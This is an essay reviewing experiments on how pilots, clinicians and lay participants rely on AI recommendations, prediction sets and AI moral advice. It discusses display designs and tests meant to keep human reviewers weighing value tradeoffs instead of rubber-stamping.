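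Reviewers of value tradeoffs usually lack the feedback that people used to correct for miscalibration in the dots task. In Li and Steyvers's model, learning requires knowing whether the AI was right, which they call g. When the AI judges how much weight to give a value, a reviewer can usually observe only whether its recommendation matches what they would have chosen. Reviewers will come to trust the AI if they share its priorities and distrust it if they don't, without learning whose priorities are better. Asking patients whether they would choose the same treatment again provides some new information, but their answers are also value judgements, and each patient has experienced only one of the treatments.

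The results on hedging apply only partly to value tradeoffs. Kim, Liao and colleagues found that "I'm not sure" led more people to blame the AI's limitations, while "It's not clear" led more people to blame conflicting information or the difficulty of the question. The second explanation is closer to the truth when a recommendation depends on a debatable weighting of values. But general hedges like "It's not clear" had a weaker effect on accuracy than first-person ones.

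A good factual record could discourage reviewers from questioning the weights. In the photograph experiments, people who lost trust in the AI's confidence also lost trust in its answers. If trust spreads the same way, reviewers who have seen software predict survival accurately for years may stop asking how much survival should count. None of these experiments tested this. An organisation could test it with seeded cases in which the predictions are accurate but its own policy rules out the weights.

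## Showing reviewers competing options

A confidence level can show reviewers that a recommendation may be wrong, but not what else they could choose. Pilots who doubted the NASA planner's choice of airport, for instance, had to look up the alternatives one at a time. Showing a competing option beside the recommendation saves reviewers some of that searching.

Under the effort rule, showing a competing option reduces the effort of checking, whereas showing a confidence level changes the reviewer's estimate of the chance of error. Suppose a check is worth 0.8 units of trouble to a reviewer but takes 5. If most of that effort goes into finding and scoring an alternative, and the software has already done this, comparing the two options might take only half a unit. Checking would then be worthwhile in every case, even with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time. But the figure of 0.8 assumes that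 the comparison catches 80% of errors, and people can look at two options without comparing them well.

Displays can present options in four ways. Here they are for the three treatments in the earlier example, where A is best for survival, B is best for quality of life and C is a compromise:

| Display | What the screen shows | How a reviewer could avoid weighing the objectives |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Choose A | Approve A |
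| Recommendation with a backup | Choose A, or failing that C | Approve A without reading about C |
| Unranked set | A and C, in no particular order | Pick the more familiar treatment |
| Information without a recommendation | The scores of A, B and C on both objectives | Look at survival and ignore quality of life |

Reviewers who see an unranked set of options or a plain table of scores have no recommendation to approve, so they can't rubber-stamp in the strict sense, but they can still choose without much thought.

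### Looking at an alternative without comparing it

In the most revealing experiment on showing reviewers competing options, Layton, Smith and McCoy gave 30 airline pilots four simulated flights with bad weather ahead and asked them what the aircraft should do (*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, 1994). The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

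Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, one leg at a time, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case began.

In Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, storms covered a large area. The computer, which treated the weather forecast as certain, automatically suggested a route to the east, between two severe thunderstorms. This was a poor route because summer storms in Texas can grow and merge. A route further west was better.

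| | Drew their own routes | Could request a route | Received a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The rise from one pilot to four is suggestive at best, since an exact test comparing the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.3. Nine of the ten pilots who received a route automatically also worked out an alternative, so at least three of the four who accepted the poor route had worked out another one first.

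Several pilots made the same mistake. They saw the suggested eastern route, generated a western one and checked it for turbulence. They rejected the western route only because they found moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. With no other alternative in mind, they went back to the eastern route without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

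Psychologists call this strategy of ruling out options on one criterion at a time "elimination by aspects". Suppose the western route scores 0.4 for a smooth ride and 0.9 for distance from storms, while the eastern route scores 0.9 and 0.2. A weighted sum favours the western route unless smoothness gets more than 58% of the weight, which is more than most pilots would give it. But a pilot who insists on at least 0.5 for smoothness eliminates the western route immediately.

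These pilots went wrong by applying a minimum only to the alternative, not by having one. If they had also required 0.5 for distance from storms, the eastern route would have failed too, and they would have had to weigh one fault against the other or look for a third route.

The pilots were still rubber-stamping, because they never weighed the two routes against each other, although a log of the screens they opened would have made them look diligent. But they did not trust the computer blindly, and Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label.

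Case 1 suggests that having pilots look closely at the route might have helped. The ten pilots who drew their own routes had to zoom in on a point where the shortest path passed close to a forecast storm, and six of them chose to stay further away. Of the 20 pilots with more help, 18 accepted the computer's route, most after looking at it only on a map of the whole country. Both routes were reasonable in that case, but accepting a route with so little checking could be dangerous in another.

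Drawing routes by hand also had drawbacks. In Case 2, four of the ten pilots without routing help flew south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Of the 20 pilots with routing help, 19 went north. In Case 3, the one pilot who chose the eastern route without any suggestion picked each leg separately and never compared the whole route with a western one.

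Layton and colleagues therefore proposed that the computer find the best route in each general direction and leave the choice to the pilot. They expected this to make pilots look at the data that distinguish the routes. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. Their experiment didn't include such a display, so it tested neither prediction.

### Fuel, time and distance from a storm

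Case 4 is closer to a disagreement about values. A single thunderstorm near Dallas lay across the route from Albuquerque to New Orleans and was drifting slowly north-east. Passing to the north was quicker, but pilots normally avoid the side a storm is moving towards. Passing to the south used 368 lb more fuel, about 2%, and took three minutes longer. Pilots could also stay on the original route and fly above the storm.

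| | North | South | Original route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew their own routes | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Could request a route | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Received a northern route automatically | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Overall, 17 pilots went north and 10 went south. Layton and colleagues regard both choices as acceptable and conclude that software should let pilots explore their own options, because nobody can say objectively who is right.

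The split could come from different values, different estimates of the storm risk, or both. Suppose two pilots agree that the northern route has a 4% chance of running into the storm. One considers that as bad as burning an extra 5,000 lb of fuel, and the other as bad as burning 20,000 lb. The expected penalty for going north is 200 lb for one and 800 lb for the other, compared with 368 lb for going south, so they choose differently. But two pilots who both put the harm at 10,000 lb would also split if one thought the chance was 2% and the other thought it was 6%. Better weather data could settle the second disagreement but not the first. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and its authors mention both.

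The automatic suggestion may have persuaded a couple of pilots to go north, but a shift from five to seven out of ten is far too small to tell. Having the computer suggest the southern route to another group would have been more informative. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion again worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with six and five in the other groups. Perhaps pilots who are given one route have more energy to draw another, but in Case 1 none of the 20 pilots with routing help worked out a second direction.

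### A first choice and a backup

A US Army experiment from the 2010s tested a recommendation with a backup more directly. An AI agent offered 53 students two plans for each of eight missions and marked the one it preferred. That plan was right in five of the eight missions, so a student who always approved it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

The researchers varied how much the display revealed about the agent's thinking, which they call transparency. The simplest level showed the plans and the agent's reasons. A fuller one added the outcomes the agent expected, and the fullest also showed how uncertain those predictions were.

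Students correctly rejected the agent's first choice most often when they could see the uncertainty, and their measured workload did not rise. This is encouraging because a correct rejection requires noticing that the AI is wrong. However, the researchers report no significant gain from adding uncertainty to the projections, so the projections themselves may account for most of the benefit.

The students also had an unusually strong reason to check, because the error rate was 37.5%. At that rate, a check in the earlier example would be worth 0.375 × 0.8 × 50 = 15 units, three times the 5 units it requires. They would have much less reason to read about the backup plan if the AI's first choice were right 98% of the time. The agent always offered two plans, so we can't tell from the results how much the second plan helped.

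*Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) reports that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty could make a system less usable and less trusted. Lower trust might be appropriate for an agent that is wrong three times in eight, but lower usability is harder to defend, since people may stop reading a display they find awkward.

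The missions had right answers, so the backup was either correct or a distraction. With a value tradeoff, the backup may be better for some patients and worse for others. Labeling it "second choice" would then hide whose priorities it suits, which is the most useful fact about it.

### Describing the problem and leaving the response to the pilot

An alternative is to drop the recommendation and show only the information behind it. Aviation researchers call this a status display, as opposed to a command display, which recommends an action. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a simulator experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that compared the two types of display.

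Each of 27 commercial pilots flew 20 approaches, 16 of which involved ice on either the wings or the tail. Nine pilots had no aid, nine saw where the ice was and nine saw what to do about it. The aid was right 70% of the time. The results include these stall rates, which are not broken down by type of display:

| Information from the aid | Stalls |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

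Taken at face value, these rates mean that an aid with 70% accuracy would lead to stalls about 39% of the time, which is worse than having no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no aid. That helps explain why McGuirl and Sarter went on to test whether updated confidence information could make such an aid safer.

Both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than the unaided group, but those with the status display made fewer errors than those with the command display. Bragg and colleagues conclude that a command display may be preferable in an emergency that requires an instant response, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would have serious consequences.

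Removing the recommendation therefore reduced the damage without preventing it. A wrong diagnosis leads almost directly to a wrong action, because a pilot who believes the ice is on the tail will respond to tail icing. A table of treatment scores leaves much more to the reviewer, who still has to weigh survival against quality of life. A status display thus suits value uncertainty better than the icing problem on which Sarter and Schroeder tested it.

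Software can also withhold only the recommendations that are likely to be wrong. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed patients who could have several conditions at once. Some saw all the AI's predictions, while others saw only some of them. Inaccurate AI made diagnosis and treatment less accurate, and hiding predictions reduced this effect.

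But it also changed the balance between false positives and false negatives. As with the aneurysm detector, that balance reflects a value judgement, and here a design choice about when to leave part of the screen blank shifted it. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy might not notice the change.

### Ranked airports and coloured warnings

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared recommendations with a more elaborate kind of status display. They had 32 professional pilots from four German airlines fly three simulated flights, each of which ran into a problem that raised the question of where to land. Eight pilots used each of four displays:

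- The baseline was a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel.
- The recommendation display ranked the airports and marked up to three of them as suitable. It used a weighted sum of scores, and pilots could edit the criteria.
- Continuous support recommended nothing. It highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, and pilots could use it before anything had gone wrong.
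- The combined display provided continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The third flight tested overreliance. Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the software's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. The software didn't account for the many other aircraft that would also be heading there. The researchers counted pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. Most of the others went to Berlin, which the software had not recommended because the weather there was slightly worse.

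| Display | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Chose Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant. The display also offered backups, so a short ranked list did not protect pilots from a bad top recommendation. Almost everyone without AI chose Berlin, but nobody who saw only recommendations did. This looks like the fixation that Layton and colleagues warned of 30 years earlier, although the software's red warnings about Berlin's slightly wet runway probably contributed.

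Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support allows designers to include recommendations with less overreliance, but their numbers are too small to establish this. They tested each AI display against the baseline but not against the others, and a difference between six and three pilots out of eight could easily be due to chance. The word "overreliance" also doesn't fit the pilots who chose Hanover with the baseline or continuous support displays. They made the same mistake, but without accepting any advice, because those displays recommended nothing.

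Continuous support was not neutral either, because pilots who considered the wet runway harmless still found its red highlight hard to ignore. Somebody had to decide how wet a runway must be before the display marks it red, so a display without recommendations can still contain a value judgement. Similarly, colouring every survival score below 0.7 in a table of treatment scores would push reviewers towards treatments A and C.

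The results on decision time are mixed. After an engine failure on the first flight, pilots with any of the AI displays decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner than those with the baseline, though the smallest difference was not significant at the 5% level. On the second flight, pilots with the combined display decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was also not significant (p = 0.073). On the third, decision times did not differ detectably.

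Even the clearest time savings depend partly on when the researchers started timing, which was when the pilot opened the display in the emergency or switched it to emergency mode. Pilots with continuous support had been able to study the airports before that, so some of their thinking was not timed. This is a real advantage for pilots, who have more time to spare in normal flight than in an emergency. A doctor who reviews a queue of unrelated cases has no similar chance to study them beforehand.

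On the second flight, pilots did weigh a tradeoff. A passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the software recommended Casablanca, the closest airport. Four pilots who had helped design the scenario said they would rather stay in Europe, partly because they expected better medical care there. In the experiment, 14 pilots said they generally preferred Faro in Portugal, but 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca because it was about ten minutes closer. Nearly all the pilots without AI made the same choice, so there is no sign that the recommendation influenced them. The way options are shown may hardly matter when one objective clearly dominates.

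A few pilots edited the software's criteria when they disagreed with them or didn't see their preferred airport on the list. One reconsidered his choice after no change to the settings made the software recommend it. Others relaxed the criteria until their favourite appeared and took that as confirmation. Letting reviewers adjust the criteria can show them how much a recommendation depends on those criteria, but it also lets them keep adjusting until they get the recommendation they wanted.

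### Prediction sets

The best-developed method for producing an unranked set is conformal prediction, which gives reviewers a list of possible answers that is longer when the AI is less certain. The software first takes past cases with known answers and calculates a score for each one:

s = 1 − (the probability the AI gave to the right answer).

A high score means the AI considered the right answer unlikely. Given 99 past cases, the software sorts their scores and uses the 90th smallest as its threshold, so that its lists include the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the threshold is 0.85, the software lists every answer to a new case with a score below 0.85, or a probability above 15%.

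If the AI gives three diagnoses probabilities of 92%, 5% and 3%, the doctor sees only the first. With probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%, the doctor sees all three. If new cases resemble the old ones, the lists are guaranteed to include the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average, but not for each kind of case, so the longer lists could miss it more often than the short ones.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether such lists help. In the main experiment, 450 people recruited online each either identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, labelled the emotion in Reddit comments or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the AI's top three answers and others saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right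 answer about equally often.

On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed answers. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. Conformal sets were shorter on average, so the gain may come from having fewer answers to consider as well as from seeing how uncertain the AI was.

Competing options may have helped without making people think harder. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer, which made them ordinary recommendations. On the emotion task, people would have done better by copying the AI's top answer, which was right 67.2% of the time. People were not consistently faster or slower with conformal sets than without help.

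Cresswell and colleagues also found that people given conformal sets chose an answer from the list 92% to 99% of the time, very close to how often the lists contained the right answer. This match could reflect well-judged trust, but people may have rejected the wrong lists, so the measure has the same weakness as an agreement rate. A measure of vigilance would be how often people looked beyond the list when the right answer wasn't on it, but the trial's main results cover accuracy, time and adoption.

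*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. A doctor who sees three diagnoses without probabilities can't tell whether they are equally likely or one is much more likely than the others, and so doesn't know how much weight to give the list against their own judgement. Hiding the ranking means reviewers can't simply approve the top option, but it also withholds information that a careful reviewer would want.

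Clinical research on the method has concentrated on the software. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 papers on clinical applications and noted that most of the work had no input from practising clinicians. Newer work, such as *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, compares the software's lists with expert judgement. Several experts labelled each image of cervical cells, which produced a set of answers that at least one expert considered right. The software's lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones as well. Reviewers have to spend time on these extra entries and may learn to ignore the rest of the list.

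A hospital could build a similar set for a value tradeoff. Suppose 55% of a patient panel would choose treatment A, 38% C and 7% B. A list of A and C would cover 93% of the panel's choices. A longer list would indicate disagreement among patients rather than doubt about a diagnosis. The guarantee would apply only to what similar patients tend to choose, and a patient who preferred B would not find it on the list.

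### Moving along a range of radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy is a clearer example of competing options that sacrifice different things. Beams that reach a tumour also pass through healthy organs, so a higher dose to the tumour usually means more damage elsewhere. Before planning, someone has to outline the tumour and the organs on a scan, and AI can now help with this. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* describes maps that mark where such outlines are doubtful, though the method had not been validated in clinical practice. These maps show factual uncertainty, and even a perfect outline would not settle how much tumour dose to give up to protect an organ.

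In multicriteria planning, the software calculates many plans and discards any that another plan beats on every objective. The clinician then moves a slider through the remaining plans and watches the doses change. Here are four imaginary plans for a tumour near a salivary gland, with radiation doses in gray (Gy):

| Plan | Share of the tumour that gets the full dose | Average dose to the gland |
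|---|---|---|
| P | 99% | 32 Gy |
| Q | 97% | 26 Gy |
| R | 94% | 22 Gy |
| S | 96% | 28 Gy |

Q is better than S in both respects, so the software drops S. Going from P to Q spares the gland 3 Gy for each percentage point of tumour coverage given up, but going from Q to R spares it only about 1.3 Gy per point. A clinician who would give up a point of coverage only if it spared the gland at least 2 Gy should therefore stop at Q. The slider lets the clinician discover this threshold without stating a weight in advance.

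This filter would also keep treatment E, the compromise that never ranked first in the earlier example, because neither A nor B beats it on both objectives.

The slider still has to start at some plan, and a hurried clinician could just approve that one. The obvious measures, plan quality and planning time, would not reveal this. P, Q and R are all efficient plans, so any of them could score highly on quality, and approving the starting plan immediately would take the least time.

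A swap test would work better, with the slider starting at P for one group of clinicians and at R for the other. If the first group stays near P and the second near R, the starting point is strongly influencing their choices. Researchers could also plant a case in which every plan on the slider exceeds a safe dose to the spinal cord, to see who notices that none of the options is right.

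## Showing reviewers the values behind a recommendation

A slider or a list of treatments leaves reviewers to work out which priorities favour which option. A more direct display could show this beside the recommendation. For example, it could recommend treatment A and add that A ranks above B only if survival gets more than 60% of the weight, and that the hospital hasn't decided whether survival should get that much.

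Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows reviewers an AI's uncertainty about value tradeoffs and measures whether they check its recommendations more. A good experiment would give two groups the same recommendations and show only one group how much those recommendations depend on the weight given to each value. It would also need something like a swap test to measure deference. The closest experiments show people an AI's reasons, explain its uncertainty about facts, or offer advice on moral dilemmas.

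### Reasons that win agreement

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested written rationales for AI recommendations in a real health-equity competition in 2024. The 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged which of 48 entries met the minimum standard for the next round. Some criteria could be settled by facts, while others depended on personal judgement. Screeners worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

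Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Adding a rationale did not significantly change how often they followed the AI on objective criteria, but they followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

The second result is more relevant to value tradeoffs. It is discouraging because the reasons had the most influence where no fact could show them to be wrong. But we can't tell from the experiment whether participants were persuaded or simply deferred. The rationales also supported only one verdict, whereas a display of uncertainty about values would have to give the case for the other verdict too.

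Mouse tracking provided some evidence that screeners scrutinized the recommendations. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were shown a rationale. Looking closely may have exposed mistakes, or screeners who already disagreed may have looked for support.

Written reasons can also make people neglect knowledge that they have and the AI lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people recruited online played hiring managers. A formula determined the right hires by weighting education at 1, experience at 1.2 and personality fit at 1.5. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not given personality fit, which carried about 40% of the total weight.

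For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI could see personality fit. For the next 20, participants could see it, and the researchers told them that the AI could not. For each candidate, participants made a first choice alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final choice. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

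| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, fit hidden | Agreed with the AI, fit visible | Accuracy gained from seeing fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups followed the AI less once they had information about fit, which the AI lacked. Those who saw the AI's reasoning reduced their reliance on it less, and their accuracy improved less. The difference in improvement was only two or three points, and part of it may reflect a higher starting point, because seeing the reasoning had made people slightly more accurate while fit was hidden.

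A doctor who has talked to a patient about quality of life is in a similar position to these participants. The software doesn't have the information from that conversation, and a fluent argument for treatment A could lead the doctor to give less weight to what the patient said. The experiment also suggests that reviewers respond when they learn that a recommendation leaves out something important. But everyone received the warning and the missing information together, so the experiment can't show how much of that response came from the warning.

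The long version of the reasoning gave three arguments that all led to the same recommendation, so even that version didn't express doubt.

### Explaining where the doubt comes from

An AI can give reasons for its uncertainty instead of reasons for its answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of explanation in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people recruited online. Each participant saw eight claims, with an AI's verdict on each and the AI's certainty as a percentage. They could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, then chose between using the AI's answer and doing more research.

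One group saw no explanation, a second saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw which passages had made the AI more or less certain.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's answer when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's answer when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

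The explanations did not significantly change reliance, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they reduced checking, and explaining the uncertainty reduced it as much as defending the verdict did. The drop in checking may have been harmless, since the explanations quoted or summarised the documents and people did not accept significantly more wrong answers.

The quality of the uncertainty explanations may have limited their effect. One claim stated that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had invested in building it. The AI judged this false with only 31% certainty, and the explanation presented the evidence as conflicting. But the words cited as support came from a headline denying the claim, which the system had matched by wording rather than meaning. One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

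*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports another case in which showing uncertainty reduced checking. When a language model's answers came with uncertainty about the relations they described, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information, but they did not agree with it more often. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments increased agreement without making people better at detecting errors.

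These results raise the possibility that, for values too, a clear account of a tradeoff could feel like a substitute for weighing it. A reviewer who reads that A favours survival and B favours quality of life may feel well informed and approve A without asking which the patient cares about more. The explanation in the fact-checking task could contain the decisive evidence, but an explanation of a value tradeoff can't include the patient's preference unless somebody has asked the patient.

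### Moral advice with and without reasons

Research on moral advice is closer to the subject because the uncertainty is about values, although the people receiving the advice are making their own judgements rather than reviewing someone else's. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports an experiment from May 2023 with 1,269 participants. They read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, then judged whether pushing would be right. The advice came from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor", with or without an argument.

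| Source of the advice | Judged pushing right when advised to push | Judged pushing right when advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without one | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without one | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

This works as a swap test, and the last column gives the share of judgements that depended on the advice. Arguments did not increase that share. The analysis included only people who correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was, which may exaggerate the advice's influence if people who ignored it were more likely to forget it.

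People who followed ChatGPT's argued advice rated it more plausible than did people who followed the same words from the moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6). Yet they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. The paper suggests that people followed the advice first and then convinced themselves that it made sense. Alternatively, people who doubted ChatGPT's authority may have followed its advice only if they found it plausible, which would also raise the average rating among followers.

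The ChatGPT text dated from December 2022, and a later version declined to take a side on this dilemma. Newer work with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found that advice had the same effect on more ordinary problems. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used dilemmas such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger online for $300. In the first experiment, with 189 people in the UK, advice changed judgements equally whether participants thought it came from GPT-4o or from a philosopher, though they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

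Their third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons an AI adviser gave for its advice. Everyone judged a dilemma, discussed other problems with the adviser, and then received its advice to take the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for the advice. A second read a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead. A third read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and would feel underappreciated at $200.

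On a 100-point scale, judgements moved about 7 points towards the selfish option with no reasons and about 7 points away from it with absurd ones. The reported averages imply a move of roughly 10 points with sensible reasons, but this was not statistically significantly different from the move with no reasons. The researchers had not predicted the reversal with absurd reasons, so that result needs to be replicated.

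Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. This check would probably not stop a reviewer from accepting a debatable weight, because giving survival 65% of the weight is reasonable even if a particular patient would want 50%.

The version without reasons set out both offers for the laptop next to a recommendation, and people still moved towards the recommendation. Restating the options is therefore not enough to prevent deference, although a display that also named the competing values might do better.

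The second experiment, with 490 people, bears on whether reviewers who trust software's predictions will also trust its values. Before giving moral advice, the AI gave some participants useful answers and others nonsense, such as a suggestion to handle lazy teammates with interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants rated the two versions of the AI very differently, but the moral advice influenced both groups equally. A good record may therefore add less to an AI's moral influence than expected. But participants had seen only three earlier answers, and these were advice on problems rather than predictions that turned out right or wrong.

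### Advice as a way out of a dilemma

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* proposes that people follow advice that gives no reasons because dilemmas are distressing and any advice offers an easy way out. If that is right, reviewers may approve a recommendation about values partly because this spares them a painful choice.

The bridge experiment is compatible with this idea but did not test it. Everyone faced the same dilemma, so the researchers could not tell whether advice had more influence when the choice was harder. Participants may simply have assumed that the adviser knew something they didn't, or taken the advice as a hint about the expected answer.

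Some evidence from factual questions fits the escape idea. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered six difficult questions about films. They were less likely to admit that they didn't know when they could consult an AI, even in a version where all its answers were wrong. Adding monetary consequences did not change this. People seem to find it harder to leave a question open when an answer is available, although not knowing a fact about a film carries little moral burden.

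Other results count against the simplest version of the idea. Participants in the laptop experiment accepted sensible advice more readily than absurd advice, whereas people who only wanted a way out should have accepted both equally. In the experiment on dividing a lottery prize with a malaria charity, where the choice had real consequences, advice did not change how people divided the money.

An experiment at the US Air Force Academy comes closest to showing people both sides. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes 62 cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. They chose first without advice, then after their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and finally after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian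 deaths instead.

After the first piece of advice, 30 cadets changed their answer, and 28 of those changed it again after the second. About two-thirds of the cadets ended with their original answer. Another 19 protected civilians more than they had at first, and one protected them less. The robot and the human had similar influence.

Two-sided displays could help, since the second recommendation undid most of the effect of the first. The cadets' explanations also changed. Mentions of minimising total deaths fell from 49% to 22%, while mentions of protecting civilians rose from 33% to 57%. Very few cadets wrote that they were just following their adviser.

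It is less clear whether the cadets weighed the two considerations. They always received the advice in the same order, so they may have followed the last recommendation or returned to their original preference for protecting civilians. Their explanations could also be rationalisations. A fairer test would reverse the order for half the cadets and ask another group to choose three times without any advice.

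The paper recommends showing competing values at the same time, which the experiment didn't test. If the escape idea is right, the effect would depend on whether the screen still recommended an option. Suppose the screen shows the case for each of treatments A and B but has "A recommended" at the top. A reviewer who wants to avoid the choice can still approve A, and might do so with a clearer conscience after reading that both treatments are defensible.

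Without the recommendation, the reviewer can't avoid the decision that way, and has to weigh the treatments or find another escape, such as picking the first one listed or passing the case to a colleague. Language models rarely express indecision on their own, so designers would probably have to build this kind of display deliberately.

An experimenter could separate these possibilities by showing people one of three versions of the same case: a recommendation alone, a recommendation with the arguments on both sides, or the arguments without a recommendation. If people use advice to escape making the decision, the first two versions should influence them about equally, and with the third they should refer more cases and take longer to decide, particularly when they find the case distressing. If people are mainly responding to arguments, adding the other side should make them less likely to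 follow the recommendation.

### An argument from the reader's own values

Reviewers might take a competing option more seriously if the argument for it appealed to something they cared about. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people in the US and UK to complete a questionnaire about their values. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas and chose which of three AI advisers they would prefer to ask about a similar decision.

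In one dilemma, the user can go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a work presentation. For a participant who ranked caring for others above achievement, the replies looked like this:

| Recommendation | Reason | How often participants chose this kind of adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
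| Stay at home | You can be a better friend if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

The most popular adviser argued from the participant's values but recommended the option that seemed to conflict with them. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome another perspective if it starts from what they care about. That would be a good sign for a display meant to interest reviewers in the other option.

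A simpler explanation, though, is that the 40% might largely be people who chose an adviser who agreed with them. The researchers inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking which one they preferred. Two of the three advisers always recommended the inferred option, so a participant who actually wanted to stay at home had only one adviser who agreed with them.

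The experiment also measured which adviser people would consult, not whether they read its advice critically or changed their minds. The preference for the dissenting adviser faded when participants had to choose advisers for new tasks. Participants also became more reluctant to use any adviser as it gained control, with 12% declining to consult one, 27% to let one draft a message and 38% to let one act for them. People may like a challenging adviser when they keep the decision for themselves, but that doesn't show they would scrutinise its recommendations as reviewers.

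### Classifying a case correctly and still following the AI

Doctors who get the facts right can still follow a wrong AI when deciding what to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI's cancer risk estimate, which was deliberately wrong in half the evaluations.

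The residents classified the finding on the BI-RADS scale, then recommended a biopsy, additional imaging, a short-term follow-up or a return to annual screening. The classification is mostly a question of fact, but the recommendation also requires weighing missed cancers against needless biopsies.

| | AI's estimate was right | AI's estimate was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classification | 72.7% | 62.0% |
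| Correct next step | 84.0% | 67.3% |

When shown a wrong estimate from the AI, residents classified the case correctly in 93 of 150 evaluations. In about 18 of those evaluations (19.4%), they still followed the AI in choosing the wrong next step. These decisions were about follow-up and biopsy, not treatment.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues argue that residents were more willing to hand over the decision than the classification. They report that the reverse combination, a wrong classification with a correct next step, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. But that figure does not fit their other results. Residents chose the correct next step in 101 evaluations with a wrong estimate. If 18 of the 93 correct classifications led to a wrong next step, at most 75 led to a correct one, so at least 26 of the 101 followed a wrong classification, or at least 17% of the 150 evaluations.

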